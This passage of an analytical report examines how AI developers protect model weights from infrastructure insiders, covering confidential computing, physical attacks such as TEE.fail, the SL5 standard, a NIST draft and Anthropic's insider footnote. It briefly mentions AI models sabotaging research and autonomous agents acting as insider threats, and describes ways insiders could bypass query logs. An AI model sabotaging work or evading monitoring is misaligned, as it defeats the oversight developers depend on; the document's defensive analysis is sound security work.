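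The developer can instead run a key server on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider. This shuts out the first provider's staff, but the developer must then protect the keys and check attestation documents correctly itself, and both are hard to engineer.

A third option is to run the key server inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the developer may have to keep a machine running constantly to preserve the key. Wherever the key is kept, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of it. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline between uses.

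### RAND's three conditions

RAND described confidential computing in mid-2024 as "still nascent and not production-ready". It nevertheless included the technology in SL4, when available, on three conditions, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic restate:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. The audit confirms that this code does not leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI work requires it.

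The second condition also applies to the separate server that, in the five steps above, holds the key and releases it to approved programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require this server to be inside the TEE. A developer could therefore run its model in a genuine TEE and still fall short of SL4 if it left the key with its cloud provider's key service.

The third condition shifts trust to the people who write, approve and build the code. Someone with access to the build system could add a function that exports the weights, and auditing the source code wouldn't reveal it. The white paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results. The developer also has to withdraw key access from old versions. Otherwise an insider could start an old version with a known flaw, pass attestation,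 and use the flaw to reach the weights.

### Accelerators complicate this

TEEs began on ordinary processors, but large models run on accelerators, mostly GPUs, which have their own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights travel unencrypted between the server and its GPUs in ordinary production systems.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. This feature works only with a CPU that supports trusted execution environments (TEEs), through features such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) explains that protecting the GPU alone would leave the weights exposed, because a program on the CPU handles them in readable form before sending them to the GPU. The CPU encrypts the weights before they are sent, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. They are then readable in the GPU's memory, but a hardware firewall prevents the host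 from accessing them.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how well hardware-protected computing works on an H100 GPU. The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the host, the hypervisor and the management controller, and who can try to install altered firmware on the GPU. In one test, they read the GPU's control registers, the settings that a host administrator can normally see and change. Turning protection on cut the share of reads that returned data from about 8 percent to 0.02 percent. That left 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The host could also still see the status, size or timing of some operations and interfere with the order of some commands. The researchers couldn't assess the data path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, because much of its code is closed.

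A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each just to hold its weights, so the links between GPUs need protection too. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 leave these links unencrypted in multi-GPU mode. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise the data on them, though the equipment may be hard to obtain. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation protects these links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects weights and user data on the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

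Some accelerators have no such features. A developer can still attach one to a processor's TEE and block other programs from using it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is "not airtight", because the data reaches the accelerator unencrypted.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This requirement stops a server operations team from loading altered firmware through the management controller, but it doesn't stop a malicious NVIDIA engineer whose code gets signed. Attestation is unlikely to catch such an engineer either, because it compares the GPU's firmware with reference values that NVIDIA supplies.

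### Taking away the login

A provider can also keep its staff away from model weights by giving them no login to the host, as AWS does with Nitro, even if the host's own software can still read the memory.

With a TEE, the developer relies mainly on the chip's maker and can check an attestation document each time the model loads. With an operator-free host, the developer has to trust that the provider built the system as described, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic note may be hard for outsiders to verify. AWS supports its claim with the NCC Group review and a guarantee in its service terms. The operator-free design also has the advantage of not needing an accelerator with its own TEE.

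Staff who lose their logins may still have the administration tools that shut down, duplicate or reconfigure customers' machines, so a provider has to restrict access to those separately. The two approaches also overlap, because in AWS's own TEE, Nitro Enclaves, the hypervisor issues the attestation document, and a customer who checks the document is still relying on AWS.

### What companies have built

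Google combined both approaches in Private AI Compute, which it launched in November 2025 to process sensitive data from users' devices with its Gemini models. The system's ordinary processors use a TEE based on AMD hardware. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, run on a "hardened" platform where no one can open a command line. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says administrators cannot reach user data even in "break glass" emergencies.

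Google checks the machines against its internal reference values, so users still have to trust the employees who approve those values. An outside auditor reviewed the design, and Google publishes hashes of the programs it runs. Google's promises all concern user data. The same barriers may well protect the copy of Gemini's weights on those machines, but Google doesn't promise this, and the system wouldn't cover copies stored elsewhere.

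Anthropic's work is meant to protect both model weights and user data. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the white paper, describes a small "loader", the only program allowed to access the decrypted weights. Most of the software that serves the model runs outside the loader and can only send it requests. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

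The design Anthropic described doesn't yet keep the infrastructure insiders who matter most away from model weights. The features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't well established, so Anthropic would "rely on our compute providers" for the security of the hypervisor and the building. A provider's hypervisor administrator would therefore still have to be trusted. Anthropic called the work early research and did not commit to any particular product.

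Two other designs use the same technology for different purposes. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that run another firm's model on their own machines. The model's owner keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that aims to hide prompts and responses from the infrastructure provider, the model's supplier and Cohere itself. The service's stated goal doesn't include hiding the weights.

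| System | Stage | Weights | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Research in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use since November 2025 | Not promised | Yes |
| NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs | Available hardware | Yes, if the developer turns it on | Yes, if the developer turns it on |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Published design | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Commercial service | Not a stated goal | Yes |

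More such systems may follow. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027.

### Hands on the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with physical access uses inexpensive equipment to get around a server's memory encryption. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on current ones. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the TEE.fail equipment costs less than $1,000, one version fits in a briefcase, and the attack takes about three minutes.

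The weakness exists because server processors, to keep memory fast, use encryption that turns the same data into the same scrambled text every time, which leaves patterns an attacker can use. Stronger encryption would avoid this but would seriously slow down a server with terabytes of memory.

TEE.fail affects the TEEs of three chipmakers:

- **Intel:** SGX and TDX, on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6
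- **AMD:** SEV-SNP, including on recent chips with an added defence that hides encrypted data from the hypervisor
- **NVIDIA:** confidential computing on the H100, H200, B100 and B200, through a weakness in how the GPUs prove their identity

The damage may extend beyond one server, because the researchers extracted keys that sign attestation documents. Anyone with such a key can certify a machine that has no protection. A key server that accepted the certificate could then send that machine the decryption key for the weights.

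The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, so a technician acting alone would probably fail. A technician working with a host administrator might succeed, and in a rented cloud both may work for the same company.

None of the chipmakers treated the finding as a flaw they had to fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, used alongside a processor's TEE, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

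Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chipmakers' position would be easier to defend if they had stated it more prominently. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Besides the organisations he named, he counted more than a dozen that gave similarly confusing or false assurances.

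Goodin also listed Anthropic for saying that the TEE "includes protections against physical attacks". This seems unfair, because those words appear in the white paper's list of RAND's requirements. Anthropic's own post claims protection only against "some forms of physical attack".

Given the chipmakers' replies, an Intel or AMD TEE doesn't meet RAND's first condition by itself. A developer aiming for SL4 has to add the missing protection with guards, escorts and searches, and has to know where its servers are. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a remote user can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Intel (2025) replies that machine owners can identify their own machines during attestation. This would help against an impostor's server, but not against an insider with access to the genuine ones.

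In 2026, another group of researchers claimed that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from Intel's TEEs without physical access, by watching how programs use shared parts of the processor. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) answers that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this. Such a leak seems better suited to stealing a short key than a terabyte of weights, though an insider may need only the key.

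### Who can still do what

The table applies when a TEE covers both the processor and the accelerators and the key is on a separate server. The entries are judgements based on the designs and findings above.

| Insider | What the TEE blocks | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Host or hypervisor administrator | Reading weights in memory; taking a useful snapshot | Shut the model down; perhaps send it unlogged queries; exploit flaws in the TEE |
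| Storage administrator | Reading the encrypted weights | Delete them; keep a copy in case the key leaks; copy any unencrypted version |
| Server operations team | Loading unsigned firmware onto the GPU | Disable the server |
| Firmware engineer at the chip's maker | Very little | Put malicious code into a signed update |
| Data centre technician | Reading weights from a stolen drive | Damage the server; attack its memory, probably with an administrator's help |
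| Key administrator | Nothing, unless the key stays inside the TEE | Change the policy and decrypt the weights |
| Engineer who approves or builds the code | Swapping in a program that nobody approved | Get a harmful program approved, if reviewers miss it |

TEEs do not guarantee that a system keeps running. Gu and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the host can launch denial-of-service attacks "at will". An administrator could therefore sabotage a developer without reading any protected data.

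Insiders could also use a model without being logged, because a TEE may process requests that bypass the query log. In Anthropic's design, software outside the loader can send it requests, so an insider who controls that software might be able to query the model directly. Anthropic suggests that, for future models, the loader could run only requests signed by a safety classifier, a program that screens for misuse. It also suggests possibly limiting how much data can leave servers that hold decrypted weights.

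The storage administrator may have the best chance of obtaining the weights before confidential computing starts. The white paper covers only inference (running a finished model). The weights are normally unencrypted during training, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may defeat the protection. For models that need SL4 or SL5, they suggest either training inside a TEE too, or securing the training servers as well as possible and destroying the unencrypted weights immediately after training.

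### What the phrase promises in a policy

If a frontier safety policy says that the developer protects its weights with "confidential computing", the usual industry definition means that the weights are in an attested, hardware-based trusted execution environment (TEE) while in use. In the four grades used here, that policy covers host and hypervisor administrators by implication. The commitment is weaker if the policy says "where available" or "we are exploring", and a reader would still need to know whether the TEE includes the accelerators.

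The phrase doesn't specify who can release the key or approve the code, and it doesn't cover training or backups unless the policy explicitly includes them. It also doesn't mean that weights are safe from technicians, since Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. If a developer's policy used the phrase only in a passage on customer privacy, that would not commit the developer to protecting weights.

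A commitment that covered infrastructure staff would have to be more detailed. It might require that weights be readable only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) that include the accelerators, that no employee of the cloud provider be able to release the decryption key, that no one person be able to approve the code that runs there, and that nobody work on the machines unescorted.

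## What do the standards written since RAND's report add?

Since 2024, several organisations have begun turning RAND's levels into standards that a data centre builder or chip buyer could work from. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed, and it covers infrastructure staff much more directly than RAND's benchmark. It confines administrators to guarded rooms, requires escorts for visiting technicians, and calls for AI chips that the host cannot override. But its first version has no specific rules for management controllers or backups, and no developer has to follow it. A NIST draft names more of the technology but adds fewer safeguards.

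### Forty-three controls with long lead times

The task force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists about 50 participants, including government representatives and decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators and chip makers. The task force wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

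The task force published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. Its 43 controls form an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. For each control, the overlay reprints NIST's wording and adds what SL5 requires.

The task force chose only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A developer that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on these now. Most other controls are supposed to come from existing high-security baselines, mainly Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. If version 0.1 omits a topic, the task force may have left it for later.

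### Guarded rooms and a slow way out

Any system that can reach SL5-protected information over a network must be inside a "Red Zone", a hardened area that follows the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material. Shielding keeps radio signals in, wireless devices are forbidden, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors.

This may be the most important rule in the standard for administrators. A hypervisor engineer can normally work over the network from an office or home, but if the console has to be in a Red Zone, the engineer has to work there too. Only people with the highest personnel clearance may enter without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, explicitly including vendors, needs an escort with that clearance for the whole visit, and a log must record everything they do.

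The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", separate networks that hold the models and every system that needs direct access to them. Only code that the developer has tested and signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. An administrator who wanted to copy a server's memory would therefore need an approved program that does it, or a way to bypass these restrictions.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. RAND suggested a threshold for the similar limit in SL4, but the task force lets each developer set its own, based on the size of the model and the expected attackers.

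Suppose a developer wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least ten years, and assumes, as RAND recommends, that a thief needs only a tenth of the file. The thief would have to move 100 gigabytes, so the developer must limit all outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a year, which is about 320 bytes, or roughly 50 words of plain text, per second. A ten-terabyte model would allow ten times as much. The task force acknowledges that the method works only if models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save bandwidth, it suggests moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they go out.

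The cap restricts anyone who moves data over the network, whatever their privileges or employer, but not someone who carries a disk. The standard requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the cap, so drives containing weights may leave the building legitimately. The people who handle those drives and their keys then need at least as much scrutiny as the administrators.

### Five tiers of staff

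The developer assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), based on its access to protected models "and security-critical infrastructure". Infrastructure access therefore counts by itself, even for a hypervisor administrator who has no formal permission to open a model. RAND's caps on the number of people with access left it unclear whether to count such an administrator.

The lowest tier is ordinary company access, and the highest is for custodians of the weights. The detailed definitions are in a separate framework document, so the standard itself doesn't assign a tier to hypervisor or storage administrators. Obligations increase with each tier:

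| Tier | What the person agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality; monitoring | Periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Two-person approval; giving notice of travel | Interviews with the person and with referees |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Interviews; intensive monitoring of work on protected systems |

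Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

A company can't investigate people as a government can, and the SL5 Task Force calls private vetting "inherently limited". Its *Personnel Screening* revises the rule to give developers two options. A developer can enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates its staff, which gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal authority, or it can use the SenL tiers without the government. The task force has not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow developers to carry out the monitoring.

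Two-person approval is meant to make up for some of this weakness. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights, and the standard calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a key between people. But each developer decides which commands need two people. If a developer listed "export weights" but forgot "snapshot virtual machine", this control would not stop a hypervisor administrator from taking a snapshot alone.

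### AI chips that shut out the host

Several of the standard's controls concern accelerators. The chip must control which of its memory the host can read, and the host must be unable to override this "even with privileged access". The chip must also keep its keys where the host can't reach them, encrypt its links to other chips, and cut off the host's access to the memory involved before decrypting incoming data.

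These rules resemble the confidential computing features that some GPUs already have, but they go further on two points, one of which is protection against physical attack. Data has to be readable while a chip computes with it, so the standard requires tamper protection for the computing cores as well as for the part that stores the keys. A chip might, for example, erase its data when it detects interference. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise this level of protection today.

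The other is the misuse of approved code. An administrator who controls the host may be unable to run a new program on the accelerator, but might run many small approved operations in an order that gradually leaks the weights. The standard requires the developer to prevent this. One suggested method is to have the chip's firmware accept operations only in an approved sequence. Another is to combine small operations into larger, pre-checked blocks. The task force isn't sure that either method will work for ordinary training and research.

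Accelerators may load only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer's own engineers remain a risk, as they are with current GPUs. Developers must test a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that memory isolation works, attestation is valid and the chips reject unsigned code. A chip running properly signed firmware with a hidden function could pass all three tests.

The controls protect much better against copying than against unlogged use. The standard requires developers to screen prompts for attacks on the model, but none of its 43 controls requires a log of every query. Later versions will incorporate baselines that may add this requirement. Until then, if an administrator in a Red Zone found a way to query the model directly, the second person in the room would be almost the only safeguard.

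### Cloud, vendor and construction staff

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mostly regulates places and machines, so its rules often apply regardless of who employs the person. A technician who enters a Red Zone needs either SenL-5 clearance or an escort, whether they work for the cloud provider or the developer. The provider's administrators can't work from outside the zone. But no control is specifically about cloud providers, and a developer that rents its servers would have to persuade the provider to rebuild much of its operation around these rules.

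The standard covers staff at hardware vendors more fully than any of the documents discussed so far. It requires screening for people who can access hardware development environments or critical components, and developers must assign Sensitivity Levels to the outside personnel involved. These rules should apply to a firmware engineer at a chip maker, whom RAND's benchmark covered mainly through code audits. Contracts must also extend security requirements to subcontractors.

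A chip maker might not accept this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that AI-specific hardware comes from relatively few vendors, which reduces a buyer's leverage. Timing also limits what a buyer can obtain, because vendors have to design these features into the chip before they finalise it.

The standard has detailed requirements for the walls of a Red Zone, but none of its 43 controls is about the people who build them. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an undated prototype, lists "Distrust Construction Firms" as an additional assumption that a user can select, so a developer following the basic version would trust its builders. This could be risky, since someone who hides a device in a wall before the building opens never has to pass the interlocking doors.

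The same prototype has an option called "AI as Insider Threat", and Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. An agent that patches servers could hold the same privileges as a human administrator. Personnel tiers would be of little use against it, but hardware limits on data and on host access would still apply.

### Management controllers and checkpoints

Version 0.1 of the standard has no SL5-specific rule for hypervisors, management controllers or backup systems, but its facility and chip rules still restrict the people who run these systems. The standard refers to existing government frameworks for the start-up code of components other than accelerators.

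The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis suggests that the SL5 standard's reliance on Impact Level 6 is risky. It surveyed widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2, an audit framework common among cloud companies. Its main finding is that none of these was designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain useful. Impact Level 6 is based on SP 800-53, so it may have some of the same gaps.

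Several of the gaps involve infrastructure staff:

- **Management systems:** Management controllers, firmware tools and the software that schedules work can reach large numbers of machines, so one compromise can spread across a whole cluster.
- **Checkpoints:** These are copies of a model that operators save during training, so that they can resume after a failure. Each one is also a portable copy of the weights, and existing standards don't cover access to them well enough.
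- **Monitoring:** Tools that inspect traffic in an ordinary company network may not keep up with the traffic between accelerators.
- **Physical leaks:** Outside classified facilities, standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals that equipment gives off.

Checkpoints are perhaps the most serious of these, since they may give a storage administrator the unencrypted weights. A developer could already follow most of the foundation's recommendations. They include treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strong access and integrity controls, placing management controllers on an isolated network with the highest level of protection, and vetting firmware suppliers.

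The analysis assumes a training site with one owner and one tenant. It therefore leaves out the common case in which an AI developer's weights are on a cloud provider's servers, and gives little guidance on how two companies should divide responsibility for their staff.

### NIST's draft

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September. They devote two short paragraphs to insiders, warning that "trusted employees, contractors, or administrators" could steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models. The contractors could include a cloud provider's staff.

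The recommendations are less specific and have no section on insiders. The most relevant one is confidential computing, which Guo and Tomlinson recommend as protection against data centre operators. They also recommend "zero trust", an approach in which systems check every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. Zero trust would help if it applied to the hypervisor's console and the storage system as well as the AI gateway.

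Guo and Tomlinson also recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions. They intend this to prevent mistakes such as releasing the wrong model, but the same approval could be required for copying a storage volume or attaching a disk. They want monitoring systems to report on administrative access, and mention that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves.

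The draft describes firmware threats better than it addresses them. It explains that attackers can take over management controllers through leaked credentials or insecure interfaces, but it offers no specific remedy for those controllers. Its main firmware remedy is a hardware root of trust, an unchangeable component that checks software before it runs, which again does little about a vendor's own engineers.

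It also discusses hypervisors, but mainly the danger of a customer breaking out of a virtual machine. It covers the administrator who is supposed to control the hypervisor only in its general warning about insiders. The table applies the four grades to the texts that are detailed enough to grade.

| Document | Insiders as a threat | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
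|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Named | Named for the host; implied for the hypervisor | Named for accelerators; implied elsewhere | Implied: enclaves, speed limit | Named: escorts, two people present |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Named | Named: mostly attacks by customers | Named: including management controllers | Named: few specific safeguards | Excluded |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Named | Implied: management systems | Named: including management controllers | Named: checkpoints | Named: physical attacks, leaking signals |

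As with RAND's levels, the grade doesn't measure how strong a protection is. The SL5 speed limit would hinder a storage administrator even though it doesn't mention storage, while NIST's discussion of storage systems would hardly hinder one.

### Two standards still out of view

Two further texts may fill some of these gaps. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on 22 and 23 July lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND called "RAND SL3 Standard", but RAND does not appear to have published the standard. The standard could matter more to most developers than anything written about SL5, because SL3 is the first level at which insiders count as a threat. It could also settle whether hypervisor and storage administrators count toward the limit of 20 people who can copy weights.

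The draft leaves out technicians and guards. Whether they are covered depends on a framework for the whole data centre, which Guo and Tomlinson describe in the draft as an ongoing effort. Tomlinson, who works at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave a talk at the workshop on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework". The workshop also had a session on physical and personnel security, and a talk by the SL5 Task Force's Luis Cosio on adapting the intelligence agencies' facility rules to AI data centres.

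In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE also released a standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, which is meant to lock model weights to approved hardware. If it works, a storage administrator who copied the weights couldn't run them on unapproved hardware. But Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

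### Research ideas are easier to carry out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. They identified 44 attack vectors and proposed five levels of protection. Specific controls on insiders begin at the third level, as in RAND's levels for model weights.

Protecting insights takes different safeguards, because an insight may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at someone's screen. A limit on transfer speed that would delay the theft of a terabyte for years would let a few lines of code through in seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight.

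Infrastructure staff can undermine this compartmentalization. A developer might divide its research into ten compartments but have one storage team look after all of them. Unless each compartment has its own keys or administrators, that team could read the research in all ten. The same could happen with weights, but the speed limit on them would remain as a second obstacle.

### Would this much security stop research?

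The main objection to strict controls is that they would slow AI research, perhaps enough to put a developer behind its competitors. The standards' supporters take this seriously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the top two levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks reaching SL5 while staying productive would take "unprecedented coordination" across the industry and governments.

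The SL5 standard has some clear drawbacks. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights, but they couldn't write code, run it and adjust it inside a Weight Enclave. The wider SL5 network has no outside connections, so a developer apparently couldn't sell online access to a model it protected this way. Training across several sites would also be harder. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train one model, but the SL5 standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. The task force lists multi-site training as a major open question.

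Its main response is to keep the strictest rules for a small part of the system. Outside the enclaves, researchers and AI models can run experimental code in confined environments without full human review. A capable model inside an enclave could also send out a short plan for weaker models outside to carry out. This seems a good answer for research that doesn't touch the weights, but it helps much less with interpretability or with training across several sites.

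Another reply is that a developer can prepare the buildings, chips and vetting now and accept the daily restrictions only when its models become dangerous enough. This delays most of the inconvenience, but the developer must pay for construction first and might never use what it built. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also let each organisation choose what to protect. RAND expects the burden to be small at the lower levels because most leading developers may already follow many of the practices for protecting insights.

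Two-person approval, separate checkpoint storage and a hardware speed limit could stop a lone storage administrator, who has no billion-dollar budget, even in a system that an intelligence agency could eventually defeat. None of these measures requires a developer to adopt SL5 as a whole. A more pessimistic objection is that no company will accept the isolation SL5 calls for, and that a determined state would get through anyway. Even if that is right about states, it is a weaker argument about insiders.

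### Who has to follow them?

None of these texts binds an AI developer by itself. The SL5 standard is an early version that the task force invites developers to adopt or criticise. NIST's publication is a draft, and private organisations may use it voluntarily. RAND calls its framework for insights descriptive, and the Foundation for American Innovation only makes recommendations.

A developer that adopted the SL5 standard would also certify its own secure facilities, through its chief security officer or a site manager. The task force itself asks whether such certification means much compared with government accreditation. Outsiders would have to trust the developer about the measures, such as escorts and entry logs, that staff at a busy site are most likely to neglect.

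The standards could still become binding through contracts. If an AI developer wrote the SL5 supply chain rules into its agreements, its chip vendors and their subcontractors would have to follow those rules. A cloud provider could likewise be bound if it agreed to the facility rules. Outsiders normally can't read these contracts, though, and only the parties could enforce them.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should not leave the security of AI developers as "a private business decision". Recent reporting, including a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, supports this concern. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that both companies are at or just below SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity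 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below it. A developer below SL3 has not reached the level at which RAND expects protection against insiders, and the task force wrote its rules for SL5, two levels higher.

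## Do Anthropic's security commitments cover infrastructure staff?

Anthropic's commitments only partly cover infrastructure staff, and it is unclear how far they cover the staff of its cloud providers. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights" from its main security standard, and many infrastructure staff have that access. Its current policy no longer states the exclusion as a rule, but Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve the protections it designed under that rule. The policy cites RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

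### Whom ASL-3 was meant to stop

Anthropic's frontier safety policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, it tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to what a model could do. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, most of all on insiders.

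The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had fairly specific rules on infrastructure. It called for centralised storage of weights, servers hardened against attack, and access through managed interfaces instead of downloads. It also ruled out ways of using a model that could bypass monitoring. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these rules with a required outcome and a list of attackers, which made it clearer whom the standard should stop but less clear how Anthropic should stop them.

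Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the later wording, which requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope are internal employees, hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that attack widely without a particular target. State programmes that target Anthropic specifically are out of scope, and so are about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The standard lists RAND's report among the guidance to follow "where appropriate", but does not cite a RAND security level.

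### A footnote about insiders

The words "internal employees" have a footnote. At first, the footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a small group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision". About a week after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

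The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic" and stay in scope. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a junior engineer who can log in to a server running Claude is sophisticated. Someone who can only request access is sophisticated too, even if a colleague would refuse the request.

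The definition affects infrastructure staff because it depends on access to systems, not permission to use the weights. The table applies the definition's wording to each role, assuming for now that the person counts as an insider.

| Role | Access to systems that process weights? | Result under version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Host or hypervisor administrator | Yes | Excluded |
| Server operations team | Yes, through the management controller | Excluded |
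| Storage administrator | Unclear: storage holds weights but may not "process" them | Unclear |
| Data centre technician | Physical access, which the footnote doesn't mention | Unclear |
| Firmware engineer at a hardware vendor | Usually none, though the engineer's code runs there | In scope as a basic insider |

RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers threats from insiders such as senior researchers, who would very likely be sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

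The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. On weapons, Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats them, than through theft. It didn't think the few employees who might be able to steal a model changed the risk much. On models that can automate AI research, it expected the danger to come from sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

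Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with both. He argued that people may steal a model for commercial reasons, and that the copies could then spread to people who want weapons. He also argued that a model that speeds up AI research would be dangerous if a less careful developer obtained it. He suspected that Anthropic had changed the footnote because the company did not meet the old one, although he accepted there could be innocent explanations.

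His most practical objection was that criminals commonly get in by taking over an insider's account. He doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised crime, which remains in scope, if it didn't have to withstand its own insiders. Anthropic has a partial answer, because a remote hacker with an employee's password still lacks the physical security key and the second person's approval needed to access the weights. But a bribed employee has the key, and an administrator of the underlying machine may not need the key or the approval.

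### The 2025 controls, layer by layer

Anthropic reports more than 100 new controls for ASL-3 and describes the main ones. The table grades them using the four grades from earlier.

| Control | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Implied | Silent | Implied | Silent |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Implied | Silent | Implied | Silent |
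| Reviewed and signed code changes | Implied: "security infrastructure" | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Approved software only | Silent: covers staff devices | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Network and cloud rules | Implied: review of infrastructure changes | Silent | Named: encryption, restricted locations | Silent |
| Physical security | Silent | Silent | Named: destruction of old media | Named for offices |
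| Vetted hardware vendors | Silent | Implied | Silent | Named |
| Equivalent controls at partners | Implied | Implied: "integrity verification" | Implied | Implied |

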